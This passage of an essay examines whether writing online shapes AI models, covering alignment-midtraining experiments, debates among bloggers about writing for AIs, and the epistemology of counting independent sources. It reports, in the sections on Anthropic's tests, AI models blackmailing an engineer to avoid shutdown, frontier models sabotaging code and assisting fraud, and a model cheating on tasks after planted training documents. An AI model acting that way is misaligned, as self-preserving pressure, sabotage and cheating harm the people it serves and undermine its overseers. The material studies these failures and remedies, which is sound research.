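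Developers can use less text, and don't need to flood the internet with it, because they can choose when a model trains on it. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of good examples in a final stage of training, less than a tenth of what they used when they spread the examples throughout. After post-training, and with no instruction to behave well, this model chose badly on 15% of the main questions, compared with 13% for the model trained on good examples from start to finish.

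### When developers add the text themselves

Anthropic has applied this remedy to its commercial models. In earlier tests, Claude models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think that in other situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits their explanation.

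Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for a reward. So fiction can work better than Silverbook's results suggest. The stories narrated a character's reasons as well as its actions, but the researchers say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

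*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, showed that added documents can change what a model learns from later training. The researchers gave two models the same training in good behaviour, but first trained each on documents about a different statement of values. The two models ended up with different values.

Researchers disagree about the best time to add such text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The reflections made up only 0.55% of the tokens. Models trained on them from the start followed the intended values better than models trained on them only at the end. On a test of risky choices in moral dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points to 19 with a larger model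 and five times as much text. Adding the reflections only at the end was still enough to make models resist users who tried to trick them into harmful answers.

Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the documents from Tice and colleagues on a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy was trained on the documents about good AIs, one on those about bad AIs, and one on neither. All three then had extensive reasoning training but no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, they finished in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On five of seven more realistic chat tests, the "good" and "bad" copies scored about the same, and each scored higher on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set. On agentic tasks, the average differences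 were not significant.

OpenAI's researchers suspect that reading about alignment makes the subject more salient to a model, whether the AI in the text behaves well or badly. That would weaken the case for outnumbering bad stories with good ones, because a bad story might help about as much as a good one. However, the experiment used only one kind of document and doesn't show how the text would have interacted with safety training.

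Later training can also cancel the effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then trained it further on 8,192 examples of the job in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the figure dropped to 13%, although the model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation.

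In these experiments, then, added text helped most when the rest of the training agreed with it, which a volunteer who posts stories online has no way to arrange. (Whether any of this will matter for much more capable models is a separate dispute.)

### One flood against another

The main objection to the remedy is that it adds a second unrepresentative body of text to the first. Suppose a friend of the mayor sees 500 copies of a hostile letter on the town clerk's desk and prints 500 friendly ones. The pile is now balanced, but the clerk knows no more about the town. The same goes for AI stories. Doubling Silverbook's 300 million words of good examples would give 600 million against 700 million, but that nearly even split wouldn't reflect how AI systems behave or what people think of them.

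The new text also comes from few sources. Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million documents from only 2,671 scenarios, using six language models. Another model wrote the scenarios, drawing on material such as Anthropic's blog and podcast interviews about AI. The documents' idea of good behaviour therefore comes from a small community that thinks about AI risk. That idea may well be sound, but a reader who took the documents for millions of separate opinions would be badly misled.

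If models learn whichever view has the most text, whoever can generate the most text controls what they learn. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes using synthetic documents to make models more compassionate toward animals. Many people would welcome that, but a meat producers' association could pay for documents with the opposite message, and the side with more money would win. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad intentions could use any method of shaping a model's values, including ordinary post-training. The corpus would also still lack the views of people who don't care either way, because they would write nothing.

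Defenders of the method can reply that a developer who adds text openly is choosing a character for a model and makes no claim about what humanity thinks. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as an attempt to create a new kind of AI character that post-training can then draw out. Some of the traits they want, such as comfort with being switched off or working with many copies of oneself, are rare in both people and fiction. Even a perfectly representative sample of human writing would contain few examples of these traits, so a developer who wants them has to write the examples.

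## The view that single writers can count, and the view that none will

Most people who write for AI models publish one piece at a time and hope that a later model learns something from it. They can't generate thousands of novels or choose what goes into a training run. Gwern Branwen and Tyler Cowen think such writing is worth doing. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that one essay could have much influence under any plausible account of how future AI will form its views.

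### The case for writing now

In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern argues that people who stay silent erase their facts, values, preferences, goals and identity from future models. He would pay to be sure that training corpora included his website, and he posts heavily annotated code on GitHub so that later models will suit his purposes. He suspects that text written now could matter more than text written later. Developers increasingly train new models on text generated by older ones, so what those older models absorbed may carry over.

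In The American Scholar, Dan Kagan-Kans points out that whether a single writer can count depends on whether influence compounds or dilutes. If a writer's effect on each generation of models is r times the effect on the previous one, then after five generations it is r⁵ times the original effect, which is about 2.5 times as large if r is 1.2 and a third as large if r is 0.8. Kagan-Kans concedes that nobody knows which will happen.

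Cowen (2025), in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, says that AI systems already read the writing of everyone who has posted on social media. He suggests that people who dislike a model's view of a topic give it something more to read. He also thinks writing for AI is most people's best chance of intellectual immortality, because a great-grandchild could ask a model what they thought. He advises people who want this to write about many subjects and make clear what upsets them and what they treasure.

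Gwern's evidence comes mostly from his own case. He reports that models can identify his anonymous comments and imitate his style. He also says that a mentor character named "Gwern" often appears when a conversation turns to what the model is. The pseudonymous researcher Janus traces this character to Gwern's early, sympathetic writing about GPT-3. In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Gwern also reproduces a December 2024 reply from Google's Gemini to a user who had asked about its poetry. The reply drifted to the question "Gwern, who are you now?", though the user hadn't mentioned him.

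The unprompted appearances are the best part of this evidence. A model that can imitate a writer on request has stored information about him, but he may not have changed how it treats anyone else. A character that appears unprompted suggests some effect on the model's ordinary behaviour, at least on one narrow subject. But Gwern has published long essays for about two decades and has a devoted following, so models have probably also learned about him from the many people who quote and discuss him. A new blogger can't expect the same result. Writers who posted for years and left no trace in any model also have no such anecdote to publish, so they are missing from this evidence.

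### What Gwern thinks is worth writing

Gwern advises writers to avoid politics, current news and easily documented facts, because other people will cover them anyway. He recommends autobiography, odd incidents, obsessions, failed attempts and preferences that would surprise someone who knew only the writer's social group. This fits how training works, since a model adjusts more when it predicts a text badly. He also suggests keeping pages free of login walls and avoiding long quotations, which might cause a deduplication program to delete the whole essay.

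His ideal text is a farmer's account of building a fence, in a sub-Saharan African language that hardly exists online. The farmer explains which materials he rejected, what broke and how the neighbours who had gossiped about him ended up helping. His literate nephew writes it down for school.

Gwern is sceptical of fiction. He thinks models learn that a story's claims apply only within the story, so they don't advise people who are late for work to travel by Harry Potter's Floo Network. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues count against a strong version of this view, because clearly fictional stories about good AIs made their models behave better. A model could treat a story's facts as invented and still learn from how the characters behave.

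Gwern says writers shouldn't make things up pointlessly, but they can leave out the shameful or lazy parts and write as the person they want to be. That may suit someone who wants to leave behind a favorable portrait of themselves, but a model that learned about people from a million such portraits would represent people as better than they are. More writers would not correct this, because each would tend to leave out the same sorts of things.

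### Who could take up the invitation

Neither Gwern nor Cowen proposes a correction for selection bias, but their advice implies that more kinds of people should write if the record is open to everybody and still unrepresentative. Gwern lists non-literate and undocumented cultures among the subjects that need more text, though he thinks such text probably does little for a model's general reasoning.

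The farmer's case shows how hard this would be. He needs a nephew who can write, and the nephew needs an internet connection and a site that crawlers visit. Even then, a filter like the one Ettinger and colleagues used would remove the account because it isn't in English, so Gwern's ideal document would never have reached their model.

Many people also have good reasons not to write. Gwern acknowledges that public writing exposes people to identification by their style, and he calls those who retreat from the web short-sighted or risk-averse. But being identified is far more dangerous for a dissident, or for a woman hiding from a violent husband, than for a well-known essayist. Other people would prefer that no AI remember them. Kagan-Kans draws the "bitter conclusion" that such people must never write at all, so the written record will underrepresent their preference.

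Kagan-Kans also compares writing for AI to voting, which people do even though one vote rarely changes the result. But only registered voters can vote in an election, and each gets one vote, while a writer can publish every day. People who already enjoy writing are also the most likely to follow advice to write more.

Suppose the town clerk puts up a notice asking more residents to write about the mayor. As before, 30% of the town opposes the mayor, and opponents are three times as likely to write. If the notice makes everyone k times as likely to write, the opponents' share of the letters tends toward

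(0.3 × 3k) / (0.3 × 3k + 0.7 × k) = 0.56

The k cancels, so the share is the same as before the notice. Even if all 900 opponents and a third of the 2,100 supporters wrote, the clerk would have 1,600 letters, from more than half the town, and 56% of them would still be hostile. An appeal for more writing reduces the bias only if it has a stronger effect on reluctant people than on eager ones, and an online essay about training data probably has a stronger effect on the eager ones.

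### Alexander's dilemma

In November 2025 Alexander responded to the American Scholar article with *Writing For The AIs*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. The post gives the example of a writer who publishes a good argument for atheism and hopes it will convince future AIs.

Alexander first supposes that an AI takes a weighted average of everything in its corpus about religion, so the essay is averaged with thousands of years of writing. If the corpus contains ten billion words on the subject (an invented figure), a 3,000-word essay makes up 0.00003% of them. Someone who copied Silverbook and published 5,000 novels of 100,000 words each would add 500 million words, nearly 5% of the new total. Only the few people who mass-produce text would have more than a negligible influence.

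Alexander then supposes that the AI thinks the question through for itself. A superintelligent AI could reason far beyond anything in the essay, so it wouldn't need the essay. Anyone who recommends writing for AI therefore has to find what he calls a "sweet spot", where a well-written essay still matters despite millions of careless comments, thousands of journal articles and the AI's own growing abilities. He asks what theory of AI motivation would produce that result.

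The second half of the dilemma is convincing for arguments but much less convincing for observations. A better reasoner could work out the case for atheism without help, but it could not deduce what patients in one hospice asked for if the nurse had never written it down. Gwern allows for this, conceding that people may soon have little to offer models except unrecorded facts and specialists' most obscure findings.

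The first half is also weaker on rare topics. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so when someone asks about that hospice, the nurse's post competes mainly with other writing about the hospice, not with the entire corpus. If only four other documents mention the place, her post is one of five documents the model could have learned from, though it may retain nothing from a page that appears in its training data only once or twice.

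So there is a middle case, but a lone writer has influence there because nobody else has written enough to contradict her. The hot-dog hoax worked for the same reason. Even an honest writer can mislead a model this way. The nurse may describe her own patients accurately, but the model may still go wrong if it generalises from them to all dying people.

Alexander is tempted only by the hope that an AI able to model him would shift toward his values. He distinguishes basic commitments, such as freedom and fairness, from the particular ways of life that people build on them. An AI would already need the basic commitments before it would take anyone's wishes into account, and he is reluctant to impose a particular way of life on other people. Even if an AI left some open moral questions to an "electorate" of all humans, living and dead, Alexander doubts that a writing career would be a better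 way to vote than a short list of moral opinions. A list would also be much easier to collect from people who don't write.

### What post-training would settle

Alexander thinks the dilemma may never arise for a subject as sensitive as religion, because companies will train their models to be neutral on it rather than leave it to the corpus. Other training could also affect a model's religious views. For example, he thinks training for helpfulness already pushes models toward Buddhism.

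AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes the general case for this view, calling one more story about AI "a drop in the ocean". The group, which published *AI 2027*, notes that Claude seems to share Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal rights, although most people who write online care less about either. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on fake documents that described Claude as habitually cheating on tasks. The model then cheated more, but every kind of later training that addressed its behaviour sharply reduced the cheating.

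However, experiments by Tice and colleagues and by Kutasov and colleagues showed that post-training doesn't erase everything. Developers may also settle how a model talks about a subject without correcting its errors about people. A chatbot can decline to say whether God exists and still be badly wrong about how many people believe in God, or why.

If post-training decides the important questions, influence passes from the people who write online to the staff of a few companies.

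### Goedecke's narrower case

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, agrees with Alexander that trying to shape an AI's personality is pointless. He argues that either one writer can't outweigh everything else, or companies will take over and give their models whatever beliefs suit the companies. He writes for AI so that engineers who ask a chatbot about their work will hear his ideas, and he doesn't mind whether the chatbot learned them in training or found them by searching.

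Goedecke thinks a good post spreads mainly through the discussion it provokes. For example, Tanya Reilly's talk *Being Glue* popularised the term "glue work" for the poorly rewarded coordination that holds a team together. Far more people know the term than have heard the talk, and GPT-5 uses the term immediately when asked about coordination work. Goedecke accepts that popular bloggers' ideas will be over-represented in training data, and recommends writing more than usual and publishing without a paywall.

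This is a realistic way for one person to affect a model, but a thousand discussions of glue work trace back to one talk. As evidence that the problem is common, they are weaker than a thousand separate discoveries but stronger than a thousand pasted copies, because many of the people who adopted the term had presumably noticed the problem in their own teams. A model that picked up the term would have learned that engineers find the idea useful, and perhaps also that the problem is more common than it is.

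Goedecke also rejects Cowen's suggestion that writers should try to win over AI readers. Cowen conjectures in *Should you be writing for the AIs?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that models might pass on more of a writer's ideas if the writer convinces them that he is important, since people tend to cite those who cite them. Goedecke replies that being nice to AIs won't work any better than being nice to Google's search results. Neither man offers a test, but Goedecke's position fits better with how training works, because a model doesn't choose its training documents.

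### The dispute over Claude's blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of the blackmail in its model tests was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This gave the public a reason to think that online writing shapes models. In the tests, a model controlled a fictional firm's email, which included plans to shut the model down and evidence that an executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

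Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Maybe me too’*, reported that Elon Musk asked whether it was therefore "Yud's fault", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI. Musk then added that he might be to blame too. Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of blaming the internet at large. Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026), concluded that the social return to a positive view of the world had never been higher.

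The research behind the statement is mostly about how to stop the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues began with about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in dilemmas much like those in the tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these examples reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%.

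They reached about the same rate with only 3 million tokens of quite different data, conversations in which a human user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to match the relevant part of its constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

Stories and documents about the constitution helped less and took far more text. The best mixture cut blackmail by a factor of about 3.4, and a related collection of more than 300 million tokens cut it from over 60% to 25%. The advice conversations reduced misconduct by a factor of about 20 with a hundredth as much text. The comparison is rough because the result for the advice conversations averages three kinds of misconduct, while the results for the stories and documents cover only blackmail.

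To find the source of the behaviour, the researchers ran a smaller version of their post-training on a smaller model. The rate of misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off. They took this as evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining and that post-training had failed to remove it. Kutasov and colleagues also report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in the test. Haiku 4.5's result is less impressive because it had trained on similar dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on similar dilemmas, and it came close to zero blackmail in the test but still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

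A critic on LessWrong argued in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* that none of this shows that writing about evil AI caused the blackmail, and offered two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude may have learned from stories in which people blackmail each other, and cast itself as a disgruntled employee in a scenario whose details all pointed toward blackmail. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power, and it identified blackmail as a way to gain power. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could overwhelm the tendency to blackmail without showing where it came from.

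The way Anthropic built the tests lends support to the first alternative. *Agentic misalignment* explains that the company deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). A scenario designed to alarm policymakers may well remind a model of a thriller.

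Defenders of Anthropic replied that post-training might be the best remedy for a behaviour even if pretraining caused it. They also argued that the success of the stories makes the hypothesis more plausible, because it shows that a model's expectations about AI characters affect its conduct even after further training. One commenter thought the statement on X was a side remark that Anthropic hadn't expected to spread. A co-author of the study by Tice and colleagues said that self-fulfilling misalignment was probably real but might not be the most important risk. The co-author added that the team's own critics had mocked them in much the same way, although the team had never asked anyone to stop writing about it.

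Kutasov and colleagues have good evidence that pretraining contributed to the blackmail, but not that stories about evil AI were the part responsible. A better test would remove those stories from one corpus and stories of human blackmail from another, then give the models trained on each the same post-training and scenario. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues came closest, but it also removed friendly writing about AI. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, have since found frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling material. These failures look less like film plots about evil AI, so fiction is a less obvious explanation for them.

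The LessWrong critic also argued that if such text did make AI dangerous, the company that trained the AI on it would be responsible, since most of the writers had no idea anyone would use their work this way. The critic would remove fiction about psychotic AIs from training data but keep serious arguments about why an AI might seek power, since a superhuman AI could work out those arguments anyway.

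Even if Anthropic is right about the source, that doesn't support Musk's joke about Yudkowsky. The company blamed a whole genre, written over decades by novelists, film-makers, journalists and researchers, and most of it would remain if any one of them had never written. At three-quarters of a word per token, the advice conversations that nearly eliminated the misconduct came to about 2.25 million words, or some 22 long novels. Claude wrote them to fit one company's constitution, and the people who wrote that constitution had far more influence over Claude's conduct than a blogger could expect from posting the same number of words online.

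## The view that a reader should count independent sources, not documents

Both the enthusiasts and the sceptics about writing for AI advise authors. Another proposal is that the reader, meaning a model or the people who train it, should weigh a view by the number of independent sources behind it. Whether models can do this is a separate question. Philosophers worked out most of the case for weighing views this way before chatbots existed, in the theory of testimony, which asks when people are justified in believing what others tell them.

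### When a second report adds nothing

Suppose the hospice nurse writes that most dying people care more about company than about a few extra weeks, and a second page then says the same. To see how much more confident a reader should become, multiply the reader's original odds by

P(nurse says it | true) / P(nurse says it | false) × P(second page says it | nurse said it, true) / P(second page says it | nurse said it, false)

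The second page affects the odds only through the second fraction. If its author is a nurse at another hospice, who would report the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, the fraction is 3 and the odds triple. If the page belongs to a site that copies 40% of whatever the first nurse posts, true or not, the fraction is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1, so this copy and any others like it leave the odds unchanged.

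The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used this reasoning to ask whether a layperson should side with the majority when experts disagree. His main counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Because their opinions always match his, they are exactly as reliable as he is, and a rule that gave every reliable person a vote would count his opinion many times. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower who adopts only 80% or 40% of the guru's opinions also adds no evidence, as long as he is no more likely to adopt the true ones than the false ones.

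People can influence each other and still count as partly independent in Goldman's sense. Someone might hear another person's reasons, look for flaws that person missed, and end up agreeing. They would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false, so their agreement is evidence. The size of a majority therefore matters only in combination with its members' reliability and independence. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, Goldman wouldn't advise a layperson to believe them, partly because he thinks creationists depend more on a few opinion leaders.

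Often a reader can't tell whether two people reached a view separately. Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that we should presume they did unless we have evidence that they didn't. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field very often share influences. Pollock's presumption would also be easy to exploit on the open web, because someone posting from many accounts would only have to hide the connection between them.

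### Followers who use their judgement

David Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is false in general. One of his examples, as Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, is a reliable weather forecaster. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record repeat his forecast, their agreement gives us more reason to believe it, even though they would also have repeated a wrong one. They may be good at judging forecasters even if they can't forecast well themselves. In *What to Believe Now*, a review of a later book by Coady, Alexandra (2014) finds this argument persuasive. The book applies it to climate scientists: even if most of them relied on the work of a few colleagues, their choice of whom to rely on would itself be evidence.

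Jennifer Lackey reaches a similar conclusion, which Zach Barnett summarizes and replies to in *Belief Dependence* (2019). Lackey distinguishes people who parrot a source from autonomous followers, who assess its reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare its claims with what they already believe. She thinks an autonomous follower adds support even if their belief rests entirely on the source. She agrees that a parrot adds none, but attributes this to the parrot's irrationality rather than to the dependence.

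Barnett's example is a logic exam in which Chad copies from Beth. Suppose the question has two possible answers and Beth is right five times out of six, so the odds that her answer is right are 5 to 1 (83%). If Chad copies blindly, his agreement leaves the odds unchanged. If he checks what he copies and catches half of Beth's mistakes, he is twice as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong, so his agreement raises the odds to 10 to 1 (91%). If he works alone and is as accurate as Beth, his agreement raises them to 25 to 1 (96%).

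Barnett counts a second opinion as completely dependent on a first if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. This definition accounts for Coady's and Lackey's cases without giving up the idea that dependent opinions add nothing. If we don't know what Chad thinks of Beth, his copying suggests that he judged her reliable, which is new information. If we already know that he trusts her and will copy whatever she writes, we learn nothing further from the copying. Barnett's account seems right, and it means that a discriminating follower mostly adds evidence about the source's reliability. We learn something about the nurse's reliability when a careful reader first shares her posts, but by the hundredth time we could have predicted the share.

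The same test detects dependence between people who have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who all use the same method to tell the sex of chickens. The method is right 90% of the time, and they never misapply it. When they all say a chicken is male, the probability that they are right is still only 90%, because they all make the same mistakes. The Reddit users whose manifestos came mostly from one chatbot were in a similar position.

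Coady also defends rumours. He thinks a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people prefer to repeat what they find plausible. Alexandra objects that what people find plausible depends on their other beliefs, including false ones. In medieval Europe, for example, the false story that Jews murdered Christian children spread among people who already hated Jews, and its spread was no evidence for it. Workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, but there the hearers have a stake in the truth, some know relevant facts, and everyone can learn which colleagues are unreliable. Anonymous web posts often meet none of these conditions.

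Coady concedes that Goldman's principle points toward an important truth, which he explains using economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people who see what others chose stop acting on what they know themselves. If two diners pick the same restaurant, a third with a slight preference for the one next door may sensibly follow them, and so may everyone after that. The restaurant then fills with people whose choices reflect only what the first two diners knew.

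### The effective number of sources

Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same village, whose answers tend to resemble each other. They work out how many independent interviews would have been as informative. The same formula can be applied to text. For n documents in clusters of m, with similarity r between documents in the same cluster,

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

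If documents in a cluster are no more alike than documents from different clusters, r is 0 and every document counts in full. If each cluster contains one message repeated, r is 1 and each cluster counts as one document. The denominator measures how much the similarity increases the variance of an average over all the documents.

Suppose 40 authors publish 10,000 posts, 250 each, and r is 0.95:

10,000 / (1 + 249 × 0.95) = 42

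The posts count as about 42 independent sources, barely more than the number of authors. More posts from the same authors would hardly raise that count, because each author's contribution cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.05 sources here. An author whose posts varied more, with an r of 0.5, could contribute at most two sources.

Now suppose that all 40 authors were copying one manifesto. The 10,000 posts then form a single cluster:

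10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.95) = 1.05

So the result depends far more on how the reader groups the documents than on the exact value of r. With 40 clusters, raising r from 0.95 to 1 only lowers the result from 42 to 40, while discovering the manifesto lowers it to about 1.

The formula assumes clusters of equal size. If authors post different numbers of copies, and each author only repeats one message, the effective number is (Σc)² / Σ(c²), where c is the number of copies each author sends. For the clerk's 502 letters about the mayor, that is

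502² / (500² + 1² + 1²) = 1.01

Three people wrote, but a simple count of the letters effectively represents only about one of them, because the 500 copies far outnumber the other two letters. Removing the duplicates brings that number back to three, but it doesn't correct for who chose to write.

Estimating r is the difficult part. It should measure similarity in what documents claim, since an AI system can reword a message thousands of times. But people also agree because they are right. Barnett notes that two people who each answer correctly five times out of six will agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they never communicate. A reader who treated all agreement as copying would penalise sources for being accurate. The reader should discount only the agreement that the truth of the claim doesn't explain. For this reason, a shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared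 correct answer.

### How people respond to repeated voices

People often fail to make this correction themselves. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments on whether one person's repetition can make an opinion seem widespread. In one, 177 University of Michigan students read comments in favour of preserving open space, supposedly from a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners. Each student read one comment from one person, three comments from one person, or three comments from three people. The students then rated support within the focus group on a scale from 1 to 7 and estimated support among New Jersey homeowners generally.

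| Comments read | Support in the focus group | Homeowners in favour |
|---|---|---|
| One comment from one person | 4.66 | 57% |
| Three comments from one person | 5.43 | 66% |
| Three comments from three people | 6.22 | 72% |

One person speaking three times raised the focus-group estimate about half as much as three people speaking once each, and the homeowner estimate about 60% as much. The pattern was the same among the 137 students who correctly remembered the number of speakers, so forgetting who had spoken doesn't explain it. Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity, arguing that an opinion that comes to mind easily feels like one many people hold. The repeated comments made the same point in different sentences, so removing exact duplicates would have missed them.

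A careful reader could reasonably have raised the focus-group estimate a little, because someone who keeps returning to a subject probably feels strongly about it. That hardly justifies adding nine percentage points to an estimate for a whole state. In a second experiment, 60 students read comments from employees at the music company Napster about hiring a chief executive from outside. The students estimated the focus group's support at 6.05 when one employee spoke three times, 5.60 when three employees spoke, and 4.15 when there was a single comment. Weaver told Alana Conner, in *The Sound of One Trap Flapping*, that decision makers should not judge how popular a message is by how familiar it feels, and should get opinions from people who accurately represent the larger group.

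Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested a related error using a numerical task with an unambiguous right answer. They asked participants to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. In one task, the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess was their average, 7.75. One group of participants saw these four numbers. The other group saw A's number, then the average of A and B, the average of A and C, and the average of A and D. These numbers were 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both sets contain the same information, because anyone who knows A's number can recover the others. B's estimate, for instance, is 2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9.

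Someone who averages the second set gets 9.88, because A's estimate is counted in all four numbers. The true answer was 10, so the mistake helped in this task, but it reduced people's earnings over the whole experiment. Enke and Zimmermann had explained the setup in detail and checked that participants understood it. Even so, on a scale from 0 (the rational answer) to 1 (complete neglect of the overlap), the median score was 0.68 in the group that saw averages and 0.05 in the other, with 47 people in each. Raising the stakes made little difference (0.65).

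Most participants either handled the overlap correctly or ignored it almost completely. The arithmetic was rarely the problem. When Enke and Zimmermann reduced the problem to two messages, the median fell to 0, and when they showed the same people both kinds of information, most gave rational answers. People seem to make this error mainly because they don't notice the overlap, which is much harder to spot on the web, where nobody supplies a diagram of who copied whom. Other research is mixed. *Social influence and informational independence* describes one recent study in which people gave less weight to opinions that weren't independent and another in which they didn't.

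Readers who make these errors can also add them to the corpus. Someone who has read one person's complaint twenty times may write that everybody is complaining, and that sentence will look like a separate report.

### Writers who want something from the reader

Even an independent source may deserve little weight if its author had a reason to write the same thing whether or not it was true. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may have backed more promising drugs, but if 95% of their reports avoid an unfavourable conclusion, one more such report is weak evidence about any particular drug.

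Someone writing for an AI knows who the reader is and usually hopes to change what it does, so they may choose words for their effect. Turchin did this openly when he judged ideas by whether they would make an AI safer. In *Living with Ignorance*, Alexander Guerrero considers experts who may all be biased or have interests that conflict with the listener's, and he distinguishes having no good reason to trust someone's sincerity from having a good reason to distrust it. The first, milder attitude suits most of the letters to AI, and a reader can express it as a number.

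Suppose an honest writer would make a certain claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A letter from that writer multiplies the odds by 4. Now suppose there is an even chance that the writer is a campaigner who would have made the claim anyway. The letter then multiplies the odds by

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.5

Ten letters like this would still be strong evidence if the writers had nothing to do with each other, because 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. But suppose instead that there is an even chance that one campaign produced all ten. The ten letters together then multiply the odds by

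(0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1) = 1.1

Ten unanimous letters can be weaker evidence than one. Even if the claim were true, ten honest writers would all make it only 11% of the time, so unanimity suggests a campaign.

A reader can partly avoid this problem by looking at what people wrote for human readers. If the nurse had written a post for other nurses about her patients' wishes, years before she thought about AI, that post would deserve more trust than her letter to a future model. She might have had other motives, such as impressing her colleagues, but she wouldn't have been trying to influence a model.

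### Reasons that a reader can check

One objection is that none of this should apply to arguments. Turchin tells a future AI that it could later reverse a decision to spare humanity but not a decision to exterminate it. A reader can check that reasoning without trusting Turchin, and it is equally sound whether he posts it once or ten thousand times. A model that dismissed the argument because it was copied would be making as bad a mistake as one that believed it for that reason. The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* defends a version of this point, that once you can follow an argument completely, its author's standing adds little evidence about whether the conclusion is true.

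The objection is correct, and it limits the rule to testimony, where the reader has to take someone's word for something. But many texts mix testimony with argument. Chakrabarti's arguments, for example, include the claim that few people who have thought about extinction would accept it, which reasoning alone can't establish. Goldman makes a similar distinction. A listener who can assess an expert's premises, and how well they support the conclusion, may be justified in believing the conclusion directly. Often the listener can't assess the premises, because doing so requires expertise.

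In that case, Goldman suggests, the listener can still look at how the debate went. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warns that polished speakers can seem better informed than they are. This method is riskier with a training corpus, where an argument may have no reply because the people who disagree had no interest in writing one. A one-sided collection can also mislead even if every argument in it is valid. Turchin offers about forty arguments for keeping people alive, and a reader who checked them all would still need to think of the arguments he left out. A capable model might think of those, but it couldn't supply the testimony of people who never wrote.

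### What the number of posters does show

Counting only independent sources is a mistake when the question is how many people hold a view, because a person who copied the view from someone else still holds it. If a guru's thousand followers believe a claim only because he does, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, but all thousand still believe it. Similarly, the signatories of a petition all endorse identical words, and each one counts as a supporter.

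The right number therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose again that 40 people posted one manifesto 10,000 times, and that it says AI systems are conscious. The posts amount to about one source on whether AI systems are conscious, plus whatever we learn from the fact that 40 people found the manifesto convincing. They amount to 40 sources on whether some people believe AI is conscious, if the accounts belong to real and separate people who mean what they post. A developer who deleted all but one copy would lose the count of 40 unless they kept a record of who had posted the rest.

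How often a person posts can also show how strongly they feel. A resident who writes to the clerk by hand every week for a year probably cares more about the mayor than one who writes once. A fair summary of the town's views might mention that, but it should not count her as 52 residents. Repetition is a useful sign of strong feeling only if it takes the writer effort or money, and language models have greatly reduced both. Silverbook estimates that a few dollars will buy a whole novel, so 500 reworded letters may show only that someone spent a few dollars.

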